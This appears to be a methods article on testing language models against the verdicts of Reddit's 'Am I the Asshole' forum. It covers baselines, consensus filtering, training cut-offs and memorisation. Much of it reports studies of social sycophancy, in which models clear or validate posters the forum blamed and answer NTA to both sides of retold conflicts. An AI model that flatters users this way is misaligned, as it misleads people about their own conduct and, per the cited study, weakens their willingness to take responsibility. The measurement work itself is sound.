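Researchers built several such classifiers between 2020 and 2022, using language models that are tiny by current standards. Most of them tried BERT, which has about 110 million parameters and accepts at most 512 tokens, so it did not process the end of many posts. The table lists each result beside the class balance.

| Source | Classifier | Share in the poster's favour | Accuracy |
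|---|---|---|---|
| Plepi and colleagues | Five versions, split by thread | 71% | 67–70% |
| Stagkos Efstathiadis and colleagues | BERT | 75% | 62% |
| Stagkos Efstathiadis and colleagues | BERT, rebalanced test | 50% | 62% |
| Alhassan and colleagues | BERT and three others | 78% | 78% |
| Alhassan and colleagues | RoBERTa and Longformer, long posts | 50% | 87–88% |

BERT's 62 percent is lower than a constant answer would score on the natural sample and higher than one would score on the rebalanced sample. BERT was right about 62 percent of the time on each label, so its balanced accuracy was 62 percent, the same as that of the invented model with 74 percent raw agreement. A report that gave only raw figures would make the invented model look much better. Stagkos Efstathiadis and colleagues also reached 86 percent on comments, but that task was easier because their classifier read a commenter's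 opinion, with the label removed, and worked out which side the commenter was on. The 86 percent is therefore not a suitable baseline for a model that sees only the post.

On the natural sample, Alhassan and colleagues' classifiers did little more than reproduce the base rate. Two of the four never labeled the poster at fault in more than 27,000 test posts, and still scored 78 percent.

Alhassan and colleagues' accuracy of 87 to 88 percent on long posts, apparently the best result of the period, probably comes from a flaw in the sample. The full dataset has 24,105 posts with a verdict against the poster. Two balanced sets, one described as posts of 316 to 512 words and the other as posts of more than 512 words, each contain 24,000 of them. Both sets can't have that many unless the length limits applied only to posts with verdicts in the poster's favour. If so, any short post in the "long"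 set is one that the forum condemned. About 75 percent of all posts have 512 words or fewer, so classifying every short post in that set as guilty would identify about 75 percent of the guilty posters and misclassify none of the innocent, for an accuracy of around 87.5 percent. RoBERTa correctly classified 75 percent of the guilty and misclassified 1 percent of the innocent. Alhassan and colleagues concluded that longer posts contain more regular patterns, but the classifier may have relied only on length.

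Lourie and colleagues set a harder task, with all five labels, and scored it by macro-F1, the unweighted average of the labels' F1 scores. A label's F1 is high only if the classifier finds most of the threads with that label and is usually right when it assigns it. A label that the classifier never assigns counts as zero in the average.

| Predictor | Macro-F1 on test stories |
|---|---|
| Most common label only | 0.16 |
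| Punctuation and other features of style | 0.16 |
| Best word-count classifier | 0.23 |
| BERT (best version) | 0.26 |
| RoBERTa (best version) | 0.31 |
| People | 0.49 |
| Estimated ceiling | 0.71 |

Style alone did not help predict the forum's verdicts, which is some evidence against the idea that they can be inferred from how people write. Counting words helped a little. The same classifiers did far better on short actions. Lourie and colleagues took these actions from the titles and paid workers to judge which action in a pair was less ethical. Workers chose the action built around "lying" in 132 of 180 cases, and the one built around "ruining" in 92 of 110. On this task the best version of RoBERTa scored 0.78 and people scored 0.80. The classifiers had evidently learned simple moral rules, and Lourie and colleagues suggested that the full stories were hard mainly because the narratives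 are complex.

### Which conflicts have predictable verdicts

Yudkin and colleagues provide the best evidence on how well the type of conflict predicts the verdict. Volunteers and paid participants labeled about 5,000 posts using the list of 29 dilemma types, and a language model then applied the same labels to the rest of the dataset. When the poster had done the thing in question, an average of 31 percent of judgments, weighted by upvotes, went against them.

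| Dilemma type | What the poster may have done | Judgments against the poster |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | Cheated someone who trusted them | 45.3% |
| Misrepresentation | Lied deliberately | 43.2% |
| Judgmentalness | Passed judgment on someone | 42.7% |
| Intentional harm | Hurt or offended someone on purpose | 39.2% |
| Unintended harm | Hurt or offended someone by accident | 34.7% |
| Relational transgression | Done something a friend or relative disapproves of | 32.7% |
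| Private feelings | Felt something they perhaps shouldn't | 28.1% |
| Relational omission | Not done what a friend or relative wanted | 23.6% |

Relational omission is by far the mildest type, and it appears in about a quarter of posts. This fits the heuristic that you are not obliged to do what others want of you. Dishonesty is the most severe type, above even deliberate harm, although Yudkin and colleagues warn that people who have done really serious harm may not post about it.

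Even so, judgments against the poster stay below 50 percent in every type, so a predictor that knew only the type would probably answer NTA to every thread and score the same as the constant answer. Knowing the type does help show how surprising a verdict is. A judgment against the poster is almost twice as common in cheating threads as in threads about relational omission, so a YTA verdict for refusing a favour needs more explanation than one for cheating. However, the gap between relational transgressions and omissions is only a quarter of a standard deviation, and most posts belong to more than one type, so a predictor should use the combination of types.

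Single words can be about as informative. In Stagkos Efstathiadis and colleagues' 5,000 posts, the forum sided with the poster in 197 of the 226 that mentioned "rent", or 87 percent. Their software also found a pattern, labelled as a religious word followed by a legal one, that matched phrases such as "mother in law" and "sister in law". The forum sided with the poster in all 28 posts with this pattern. That perfect record is partly luck, because the software searched for striking patterns, but always siding against the in-laws would still often match AITA's verdicts.

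### How consensus filters raise the score

Vijjini and colleagues wanted to know whether models agree with a clear human consensus, so they kept only threads where over 70 percent of verdicts agreed. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* defines controversy as the share of verdicts on the losing side, so this threshold means controversy below 0.3. The filter left about 1,500 posts, 84.1 percent of them decided in the poster's favour. Always answering NTA therefore scores 84 percent on this sample, about 6 to 9 points more than on the unfiltered samples.

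On a sample like this, a model can raise its agreement with the forum by answering NTA more often. Vijjini and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for a verdict directly, and it blamed the poster in 51 percent of cases. They then had it summarise the story and list what each side had done before deciding, a procedure they call SocialGaze. The share of posters it blamed fell to 24 percent, and its macro-F1 rose from 52 to 63. Their published figures imply that raw agreement rose from about 57 to 76 percent. Balanced accuracy rose only from 64.9 to 65.8 percent, and the share of YTA threads the model identified correctly fell from roughly 76 to 51 percent. SocialGaze may well have improved the model's reasons, which human raters preferred, but most of the gain in agreement came from a verdict mix closer to the forum's.

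Russo and colleagues found that models did better on retold posts as consensus rose. Vijjini and colleagues' results are more mixed. Their smaller models did worse on posts with 70 to 90 percent consensus than on posts with 90 to 99 percent, but every model still made many mistakes on unanimous posts. Their introduction describes the opposite trend, with models agreeing more closely with the verdicts on more contested posts.

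Unanimity is also a weak sign of clarity when few people have voted. The median story in Scruples has eight judgments. If 85 percent of the forum would side with a poster, eight independent commenters would all do so 27 percent of the time. A consensus filter therefore needs a minimum number of judgments as well as a minimum level of agreement. Because the filter removes many of the threads that go against the usual verdict, an evaluator testing for recall should also keep an unfiltered sample.

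### When a model beats the predictor

A language model may score well above the best norm-only predictor without recalling any threads, because it interprets the posts better. Its input includes the whole post, while BERT's was cut off after 512 tokens, and it is more likely to recognize that a politely worded sentence describes a threat.

In the earlier invented example, recall raised the model's agreement by 2 points, from 70 to 72 percent. A small classifier trained on the same forum might reach only 66 percent. The model would then beat the classifier by 6 points, but 4 of those would come from better reading and general knowledge. People beat the best classifier on the Scruples stories by 0.49 to 0.31, and it is unlikely that they did so by remembering the threads.

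A stronger predictor narrows the gap, but a model that reads as well as a current chatbot has probably trained on much of Reddit, which brings back the original difficulty. The result is easier to interpret if the language model does not beat the predictor, because base rates and heuristics are then enough to explain its score, although it might still remember a few threads and misjudge others.

Scruples also provides an estimated ceiling for a model's score. Lourie and colleagues imagined a judge who knows exactly what share of the forum would choose each label for a story, and they estimated this judge's score from the vote counts alone. Even this judge makes mistakes, because the commenters on a story are a small sample of the forum. A model should not reliably beat that score just by reading the stories carefully, so one that did would probably be using information about the actual votes.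 Commenters influence one another, which makes votes more lopsided than independent opinions would be, but this should raise the estimated ceiling and make the test stricter.

The test works only where chance noticeably affects the verdict. On a thread with hundreds of judging comments, the most common label hardly depends on which users happened to comment, so the ceiling is close to a perfect score and a model has almost no room to exceed it. But these popular threads are also the ones a model is most likely to have memorized.

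## Ruling out the model's tendency to side with the person asking

A model can agree with AITA's verdicts without having learned anything from the forum, by siding with the person asking. Researchers call this tendency social or moral sycophancy. A model that always sides with the asker matches every NTA verdict and misses every YTA verdict, so it scores 75 percent on a sample with three NTA threads for each YTA thread.

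Most models side with the asker only some of the time. Suppose a model clears the poster automatically on a share *s* of threads. On the rest it judges the story and gets a share *h* right, whatever the forum's verdict was. Then

NTA hit rate = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *h*

YTA hit rate = (1 − *s*) × *h*

and the gap between the two hit rates equals *s*. If *s* is 0.3 and *h* is 0.8, the model matches 86 percent of the NTA threads and 56 percent of the YTA threads. Its raw agreement on the 75 percent sample is 78.5 percent, while the same judge without the habit would score 80. Raw agreement therefore hardly registers a habit that decides almost a third of the answers. For a weaker judge, with *h* at 0.65, the habit even raises raw agreement from 65 to 68 percent, because approving of everyone is right more often than the judge is.

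A gap between the hit rates shows that the model is lenient towards posters, but not why. It may favour the user, or it may accept the poster's one-sided account. It may also default to NTA in unclear cases because it is the forum's usual verdict, and that default would be a learned norm.

### How often models clear posters whom the forum blamed

The most direct measure of leniency is the share of YTA threads on which a model answers NTA. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on 2,000 YTA and 2,000 NTA posts in *Social Sycophancy*, the first version of the ELEPHANT benchmark. They asked for free-form advice in one setting and for a bare "YTA" or "NTA" in another. The models cleared 42 percent of the posters whom the forum had blamed, with a range of 18 to 65 percent. The true rate in the free-form setting is probably higher, because Cheng and colleagues counted any acknowledgment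 of wrongdoing as YTA.

Several of the same researchers wrote *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which *Science* published in March 2026. According to *AI's a suck up*, a public-radio report on the study from KIOS, eleven models affirmed the poster's behaviour in 51 percent of threads that the forum had judged YTA.

People often quote a different number from this study, the figure in its abstract that models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", but it isn't an AITA result. Taken literally, it means that if people approved in 40 cases out of 100, models would approve in about 60. No such ratio can be computed for the AITA threads, because the researchers chose posts whose top comment blamed the poster, which makes the human approval rate zero. The difference there is 51 percentage points. The 49 may well be a difference in percentage points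 too, since it lies between 51 and the 47 percent approval rate that KIOS reports for a separate set of posts about harmful, illegal or deceptive conduct, but the abstract doesn't give the underlying rates needed to confirm this.

The study also gives a reason to measure this tendency for its own sake. In experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with an affirming model made people less willing to take responsibility for their part in a conflict.

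Li, Kang and De Bie (2025), in *Human-AI Moral Judgment Congruence on Real-World Scenarios*, used 847 of the forum's top-rated posts from 2018 to 2025, 454 of them YTA. They merged NAH into NTA and removed contested cases. The models' majority vote cleared 155 of 431 YTA posters (36 percent) but blamed only 38 of 382 NTA posters (10 percent), leaving out ties. The individual models differed a great deal:

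| Model | YTA threads matched | NTA threads matched | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.8% | 74.8% | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 69.2% | 86.3% | 17.1 |
| Claude 4.0 Sonnet | 68.5% | 87.0% | 18.5 |
| Qwen 3 | 55.9% | 84.7% | 28.8 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 50.9% | 89.3% | 38.4 |

Gemini wrongly cleared posters about as often as it wrongly blamed them. For o4-mini, the gap between the two kinds of mistake is consistent with automatically clearing the poster on 38 percent of threads and judging the rest with 83 percent accuracy, assuming it recognises guilt and innocence equally well.

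Li and colleagues told each model to act as an impartial evaluator of what "the person" in the story had done, so the poster was not the user, at least on the face of it. Most of the models were still lenient, so flattery of the user can't be the whole explanation. The posts were popular and mostly several years old, so the models had probably trained on many of them. If they had memorised the verdicts, they often failed to use them on YTA threads.

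The same study translated the posts into Chinese. DeepSeek and Qwen became much more lenient, with YTA answers on YTA posts falling by over 20 percent, while Claude's verdicts stayed about the same. Translation may have removed the English wording to which a remembered verdict was attached. These models may also be gentler in Chinese, or the translation may have softened the stories. DeepSeek R1 was both the translator and one of the judges, which Li and colleagues list as a possible confound. Running the same comparison on posts newer than the training data would help, because lost recall couldn't explain a drop in agreement on those.

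### Telling the story from the other side

High leniency could also mean that a model consistently applies stricter or looser standards than Reddit does. To rule this out, *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the latest version of the benchmark, tested models on both sides of the same conflict. GPT-4o went through 2,000 NTA posts, picked out those in which the other person was clearly in the wrong, and rewrote each one from that person's point of view, which produced 1,591 pairs.

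In one original post, a man asks whether he was wrong to turn off location sharing with his jealous girlfriend. In the retelling, she asks whether she was wrong to want him to keep it on. Someone with firm views about privacy should side with one and blame the other. The models could answer only "YTA" or "NTA", and on average they answered NTA to both sides in 48 percent of pairs. Rates ranged from 15 percent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68 percent for Llama-3-8B.

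This average needs a baseline, because a program that ignored the stories and answered NTA at random 69 percent of the time would also give NTA twice in 48 percent of pairs (0.69 × 0.69). A program that always answered YTA would score zero and appear free of sycophancy. An evaluator should report all four combinations of answers and the share of NTA answers on each side.

Forcing a choice between YTA and NTA can also make a consistent judge look like a flatterer, because a judge who thinks nobody did wrong has to answer NTA to both sides. When GPT-4o could answer the girlfriend freely, it chose NAH. Cheng and colleagues used GPT-4o to try to filter out such conflicts, but its answer here suggests that some remained.

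Wang (2026), in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a project for an AI safety course, found that 52 percent of the retellings had lost important details. If a retelling leaves out what the narrator did wrong, NTA is a fair answer. When Wang kept only the faithful retellings, the measured rate of sycophancy fell by 13 percentage points but remained substantial. Wang also found that DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before answering, gave NTA twice in 49 percent of pairs, compared with 66 percent for DeepSeek V3.

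For the retellings, Cheng and colleagues told GPT-4o to replace "Am I the asshole?" with "Is this person the asshole for doing this to me?" That question is about the original poster, whom the forum cleared. NTA would then be the right answer to both versions, but the benchmark would count the two NTA answers as sycophantic. Most of their published examples ask about the new narrator instead, so GPT-4o seems often not to have followed the instruction. Anyone who reuses the pairs should check the closing question in each one.

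Asking that question deliberately would be a useful test. A model that favours the user would call the original poster an asshole, because the user is now the person complaining. A model that judged the facts, repeated the remembered label or guessed the forum's usual verdict would answer NTA.

The user's role may matter less than the name "sycophancy" suggests. When Cheng and colleagues rewrote the prompts in the third person, the rate of double NTA answers fell only from 40 to 35 percent for GPT-4o and rose from 67 to 68 percent for Llama-3.3-70B. These models may have been following the narrator's version of events more than pleasing the user.

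### Why the retold threads should include YTA verdicts

The pairs separate siding with the asker from unusual moral standards, as intended, but they can't separate it from thread recall because every original thread was labelled NTA. A model that recognised the location-sharing story and repeated its label would answer NTA to both the boyfriend and the girlfriend, as would a model that approves of everyone.

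Retelling YTA threads from the other person's point of view would remove this ambiguity. Suppose the forum blamed a poster for reading a flatmate's diary, and the evaluator rewrites the story with the flatmate as narrator. A model that sides with the narrator would answer NTA to both versions. A model that repeats the thread's label would answer YTA to both, and so blame the flatmate whose diary was read. A model that judges the facts would answer YTA to the original and NTA to the retelling.

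| What the model does | NTA thread: original, retelling | YTA thread: original, retelling |
|---|---|---|
| Sides with the narrator | NTA, NTA | NTA, NTA |
| Repeats the remembered label | NTA, NTA | **YTA, YTA** |
| Judges the facts | NTA, YTA | YTA, NTA |
| Repeats the label for the original wording, otherwise sides with the narrator | NTA, NTA | YTA, NTA |

The last row shows why an evaluator needs both YTA and NTA threads. A model might recall a verdict only when given the original wording. On the diary thread, it would answer YTA from memory, but it would not recall the verdict when given the flatmate's version and would side with her. A careful judge would give the same two answers. On NTA threads, however, this model answers NTA to both versions, while a careful judge does not.

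Retold pairs can expose recall of a label, but even both sets together can't detect recall of who was at fault. A model with gist memory might remember that the forum blamed the person who read the diary. It could then apply that memory correctly whichever person tells the story, and its answers would match a good judge's on every pair.

A model can also answer YTA both times for innocent reasons. A judge who thinks both people behaved badly must choose YTA if ESH isn't an option, so the evaluator should offer all five labels or drop threads where the other party shares the blame. Some models also answer YTA in nearly every case.

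Here is an invented result for 500 retold YTA threads that the model probably trained on:

| Original, retelling | Pairs | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| YTA, NTA | 270 | Judged the facts, or one of the kinds of recall above |
| NTA, NTA | 170 | Sided with the narrator |
| YTA, YTA | 45 | Repeated the label, or blamed both sides |
| NTA, YTA | 15 | Error |

The 45 pairs with YTA twice are an upper limit on visible label recall. If the evaluator retells 500 similar threads from after the training cut-off and finds 35 such pairs, then blaming both sides or a general lean towards YTA could account for about 35 of the original 45. Only the other 10 or so, 2 percent of 500 pairs, would point to recall of the label.

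ELEPHANT already contains 2,000 YTA posts, so an evaluator would only have to write and check the retellings. Even without the retellings, these posts limit what recall can explain, because a model that answers NTA on a YTA thread is not repeating the forum's label. If a model answers NTA on most YTA posts and also for both sides of most pairs, leniency is the simpler explanation for both results, unless the model memorised only the NTA threads.

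### A validating tone and an absolving verdict

A reply can have a kind tone and still give a verdict against the poster. For example, Gemini answered one retold post with "YTA. While your concern for your grandson is understandable, your reaction was disproportionate". An evaluator might call this reply sycophantic if they score its tone, but would not if they score its verdict.

The latest version of ELEPHANT measures the tone of replies to YTA posts by whether they affirm the user's feelings or point of view, which it calls "validation". GPT-4o labelled each reply, and its labels matched those of human annotators at least 83 percent of the time. The table compares validation with the verdicts on the retold pairs.

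| Model | Validation of YTA posters, compared with human commenters | NTA to both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | −1 point | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | +45 | 15% |
| GPT-5 | +45 | 22% |
| GPT-4o | +76 | 40% |
| Mistral-7B | +58 | 49% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | +59 | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +71 | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +43 | 65% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +51 | 67% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +47 | 67% |
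| Llama-3-8B | +58 | 68% |

Claude and DeepSeek validated YTA posters about equally often, but DeepSeek was more than four times as likely to answer NTA to both sides of a conflict. GPT-4o validated posters most often, yet it cleared both sides less often than average. It would therefore be a mistake to use a measure of tone to correct an agreement score for siding. Validating both sides isn't inconsistent either, since a sensible friend might comfort two people who have quarrelled.

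Cheng and colleagues collected these answers between March and September 2025, and newer models may behave differently. Answers may also differ between chat interfaces and the programming interfaces that most evaluators use. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reuses 1,000 of the YTA posts and 1,000 of the pairs to compare the two. An evaluator should state which interface produced the verdicts.

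### When siding appears during training

If siding came from the forum's text, it should already be present after pretraining. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Don't Blame The Preferences* using three small models, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. Pretraining produces the base model. Post-training starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, followed by preference training on raters' choices between answers. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 finish with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, while the final SmolLM3 is a merger of two earlier versions.

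Yang and colleagues ran ELEPHANT on each copy. The columns below show how often a model validated YTA posters in free-form replies, how often it cleared them when it had to answer YTA or NTA, and how often it answered NTA to both sides of a retold pair.

| Model | Stage | Validated YTA posters | Cleared YTA posters | NTA to both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | Base | 6.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
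| | SFT | 61.4% | 81.7% | 71.0% |
| | Preference training | 51.7% | 54.2% | 47.0% |
| | Final | 52.1% | 65.6% | 60.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B | Base | 5.1% | 99.7% | 98.6% |
| | SFT | 74.0% | 88.4% | 81.1% |
| | Preference training | 87.6% | 90.6% | 87.6% |
| | Final | 82.4% | 90.2% | 87.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | Base | 10.3% | 80.0% | 76.3% |
| | SFT | 55.6% | 95.2% | 97.5% |
| | Preference training | 51.1% | 99.1% | 99.4% |
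| | Final | 52.6% | 99.4% | 99.7% |

Validation rises mostly during SFT, by 45 to 69 points over the base model. The base models validated posters about as often as the forum's own commenters, who did so 6.7 percent of the time. Many of the base models' replies were incoherent, but even among the coherent ones, only 14 to 20 percent validated the poster. The warm tone therefore seems to come from post-training rather than from the forum's text.

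It is less clear whether human preferences are ultimately responsible. Cheng and colleagues found that in datasets used for preference training, 38 percent of the preferred replies to advice questions were validating, compared with 33 percent of the rejected ones. Among Yang and colleagues' models, preference training raised validation only in OLMo 3. But Yang and colleagues acknowledge that human preferences may have had an effect one step earlier, during SFT, because much of the SFT data came from other models that had already gone through preference training.

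The forced verdicts are harder to trace. Yang and colleagues warn that each base model gave almost every post the same label, which was YTA for SmolLM3 and mostly NTA for the other two. OLMo 3's base model wasn't really judging, so the fall from 99.7 to 88.4 percent during SFT doesn't show that OLMo 3 became less indulgent. SmolLM3's drop after preference training is also partly an artefact, because the share of YTA posts on which it gave no usable verdict rose from 11 to 17 percent. It is still unclear whether the leaning towards NTA began with the forum's base rate or with post-training.

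The final Tülu 3 is nearly a pure case of the confound. It cleared 99.4 percent of the YTA posters and must have cleared at least 99.7 percent of the NTA posters in the retold pairs, so it would score almost the same as a program that always answers NTA. This is hard to tell from its tone, since it validated only 52.6 percent of the YTA posters. An intermediate version of SmolLM3 validated the same share but cleared only 9.2 percent of the YTA posters when forced to choose. That version was probably not stricter in any useful way, because it seems to have answered YTA to almost everything and gave NTA to both sides in just 0.3 percent of pairs.

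Post-training of this kind can also hide recall, because a model that memorised a YTA verdict during pretraining may still answer NTA after learning to be agreeable. A low YTA hit rate therefore doesn't rule out memorisation. Comparing the same model's YTA hit rates on older and newer threads partly addresses this problem, because siding with the asker should lower both rates, while recall can raise only the rate on older threads.

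## Comparing threads from before and after the training cut-off

If a model agrees with AITA verdicts partly because it remembers the threads, that part of the agreement should disappear on threads posted after its training cut-off. An evaluator can look for this by comparing agreement on threads from before and after the cut-off. The difference is easy to measure but has several possible causes, because the forum and its posters also change over time.

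### Building the two samples

The comparison has four steps:

1. Establish the model's cut-off, and leave a gap around it if the date is uncertain.
2. Collect threads from both sides of the gap, from the same archive and with the same cleaning rules.
3. Match the two sets on verdict, consensus, topic and length.
4. Ask the model for a verdict on every thread with the same prompt, and compare agreement.

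Matching threads on verdict prevents a change in the base rate from being mistaken for recall or hiding it. For example, a model might agree with the verdict on 90 percent of NTA threads and 40 percent of YTA threads. If the share of NTA threads rises from 70 to 78 percent after the cut-off, the model's raw agreement rises by 4 points, enough to hide a 4-point fall from lost recall. Matching on consensus, topic and length matters because some threads are easier to judge than others. The evaluator should also match on the number of judging comments, since consensus means less when few people have voted.

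How well the matching worked is worth reporting. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026), which tests whether models can fix crashes in an operating system's kernel, splits its bugs at January 2025. Of the 46 parts of the kernel with bugs before that date, 38 also had bugs after it. However, 15 percent of the later bugs were in parts with no earlier ones. An AITA evaluator could publish the same figures for topics and drop later threads on topics missing from the older sample.

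The results should also show agreement for each label, because recall has more room to raise the hit rate on YTA threads.

### Finding the real cut-off

A developer's stated cut-off can be wrong by months for the evaluator's purposes. For *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, such as when an actor died. Another model graded each answer from 0 to 2 against a reference answer. An algorithm then searched the scores, ordered by event date, for abrupt changes in the average.

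| Model | Cut-off stated by the developer | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | June 2024 | June 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | March 2024, June 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | February 2023, January 2025 |

The average score of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B fell from 0.72 to 0.19 ten months before its stated cut-off. Claude Sonnet 4's fell in two stages, from 1.25 to 0.93 and then to 0.05. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Claude's main pretraining data may have ended in early 2023 and that later training added selected newer text. However, scores for more than ten of the models they tested, from several developers, fell in February 2023, so the cause may be the questions or the web text that all these companies collect, rather than Claude's training schedule.

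A measured drop doesn't prove that the training data ended at that point. Developers train some models to decline questions about recent events, and these models may refuse even if their training data covered the event. Claude refused 95 percent of the questions about events after December 2024.

The safest approach is to end the older sample at the earliest measured drop and begin the newer one at the latest date the training data could have reached, which for a downloadable model is its release date. For GPT-OSS-120B, older threads would come from before September 2023 and newer ones from after its release in August 2025. If the evaluator used the stated cut-off instead, and half of the "older" threads weren't in the training data, a recall effect of 4 points would look like one of 2 points.

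A training cut-off estimated with news questions may also be wrong for Reddit. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, searched the pretraining data of OLMo-2, an open model, for passages from the US central bank's statements and minutes. The latest document they found was from November 2, 2022, about a year before the model's stated cut-off. The AITA threads in a model's training data could also end before its stated cut-off.

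### What new threads can show on their own

Some researchers rule out recall by using only threads newer than the training data. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had models debate verdicts with one another. They collected 3,272 threads from January to March 2025, removed the posters' later edits and kept the 1,000 threads on which commenters disagreed most. They thought the training data of GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash probably excluded these threads. The measured cut-off date for Gemini 2.0 Flash supports this.

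Each model also judged all 1,000 threads on its own, three times. On average, GPT-4.1 answered NTA on 76 percent of them, Claude on 52 percent and Gemini on 27 percent. If the models had no verdicts to remember, these differences must come from something other than recall, such as leniency towards the poster. Similar differences between models on older threads would therefore be poor evidence of recall.

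Estimating how much recall adds to a model's agreement requires threads the model trained on as well as new ones. Agreement on new threads estimates A1, the model's agreement when it hasn't trained on the thread. Recall adds A2 − A1, where A2 is the model's agreement when it has trained on the thread.

An agreement figure from an older study can't fill this gap, because the debate threads are unusually contested and a change of prompt can affect verdicts more than recall does. When Gemini judged the same threads in the opening turn of a debate, before it received the other model's answer, it answered NTA on about 51 percent of them instead of 27 percent.

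Threads posted after one model's training cut-off may also predate a later model's. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran further debates with DeepSeek-V3.2. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) gives that model's cut-off as January 2025, so its training data may include some of the January threads. The whole sample predates the cut-off of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which *IdeaTaste* (2026) gives as March 2026. The posts in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* come from the same three months, so they predate it too.

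The three other 2026 models in *IdeaTaste* have no stated cut-off. An evaluator should test such a model on threads posted after its release. The release date is a less reliable limit if the model is available only through the developer's service, because the developer could update the model later.

Threads can still be useful for evaluation after newer models may have trained on them. The debate threads are probably new to GPT-4.1 but may be familiar to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so an evaluator can compare how exposure affects the two models' agreement with the verdicts on the same threads.

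### Comparing two models with different cut-offs

The difference-in-differences method separates the effect of exposure from the effect of changes in the threads. It compares how much two models' agreement changes between two periods when only one model could have trained on threads from the second. In this invented example, models A and B both trained on threads from period 1, but only B's training data extends through period 2.

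| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73% | 69% | −4 |
| Model B | 75% | 74% | −1 |

B could have seen both sets of threads, so its 1-point fall suggests that period 2's threads are slightly harder. A's agreement fell by 3 points more:

(74 − 75) − (69 − 73) = 3

Exposure to period 2 therefore accounts for 3 points. Someone who compared only model A's results on threads from before and after the cut-off would have attributed all 4 points to lost recall.

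B trained on other threads from period 2 as well as the test threads. If commenters had recently become stricter about, say, filming relatives without asking, B could have learned the new norm, but A couldn't have. The 3 points therefore combine recall of the test threads with anything B learned about recent norms.

A third period, beginning just after B's cut-off, can help separate the two. B can't remember those threads, but the norms it learned are still nearly up to date. Suppose A agrees with 68 percent of the period 3 verdicts and B with 71 percent:

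| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could A have seen the threads? | Yes | No | No |
| Could B have seen the threads? | Yes | Yes | No |
| B's lead over A, in points | 2 | 5 | 3 |

B's lead shrinks from 3 points to 1 in period 3, when the threads are too recent to be in its training data. This suggests that about 2 points of the original lead came from recall and about 1 from knowledge of recent norms. If norms change quickly, the estimate for recall is too high, because part of the drop would come from B's knowledge of norms going out of date.

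The evaluator can also estimate how much recent norms contribute by training two norm-only predictors, one on threads up to A's cut-off and one on threads up to B's, leaving the test threads out of both. If the second predictor matches period 2's verdicts more often than the first, the difference is a rough estimate of that contribution.

Difference-in-differences also assumes that A and B would respond equally to any other change in the threads. A change in the verdict mix can break this assumption. If A's hit rate is 20 points higher on NTA threads than on YTA threads, B's is 60 points higher, and the share of NTA threads rises by 5 points, A's agreement rises by 1 point and B's by 3. This looks like a 2-point effect of exposure even if neither model has memorized any threads. Matching the threads on verdict prevents this error.

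With several models, the comparison depends less on the quirks of any two. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) warns that a model's cut-off is almost impossible to separate from the model's identity. It tested seven models on calls from 2024 whose market outcomes were known. The cut-offs of DeepSeek and Qwen fell within that year. The other five models' exposure stayed the same throughout, so their scores showed how much the calls themselves had changed. The results showed no consistent sign of a cut-off effect.

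People can also serve as a comparison. In *IdeaTaste*, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's citations matched research papers from after its cut-off better than earlier ones. Human-written papers showed the same pattern, so the difference came from the papers rather than the model. For AITA threads, an evaluator could check how often a randomly chosen commenter agrees with the official verdict before and after the cut-off.

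*Simulated Ignorance Fails* reports a clear effect of exposure on forecasting questions from late 2024, which fell after GPT-5.1's September 2024 cut-off but before DeepSeek-V3.2's. On these questions, DeepSeek's Brier score, the average squared error of its probabilities, was 0.068 lower (better) than GPT-5.1's. On questions new to both models, GPT-5.1 did slightly better, with 0.21 against DeepSeek's 0.23. The difference-in-differences estimate of the effect of exposure is therefore about 0.09. The effect on AITA may well be smaller, because many news reports repeat the outcome of a public event, while a thread's verdict might occur only once in the training data.

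### How many threads the comparison needs

Small recall effects require large samples. To compare one model's agreement on two sets of threads, the number needed in each set is approximately

n = 2 × p × (1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

where p is the agreement rate and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 percent significance level. The 0.84 corresponds to 80 percent power, meaning that the test would detect a real difference of that size four times out of five. At 70 percent agreement, detecting 3 points takes a little over 3,600 threads per group.

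With 1,000 threads in each group, as many as in the debate study, the smallest detectable difference would be 5.7 points. With all 3,272 threads from the original collection, it would be 3.2 points. Filtering for contested threads therefore makes small effects of recall much harder to detect.

Difference-in-differences uses a second model, which adds noise. If A's and B's hits were unrelated, the evaluator would need twice as many threads, or about 7,300 per period. But both models judge the same threads and will probably match many of the same verdicts, which cancels some of the noise. If the correlation between their hits is 0.5, a little over 3,600 threads per period is again enough.

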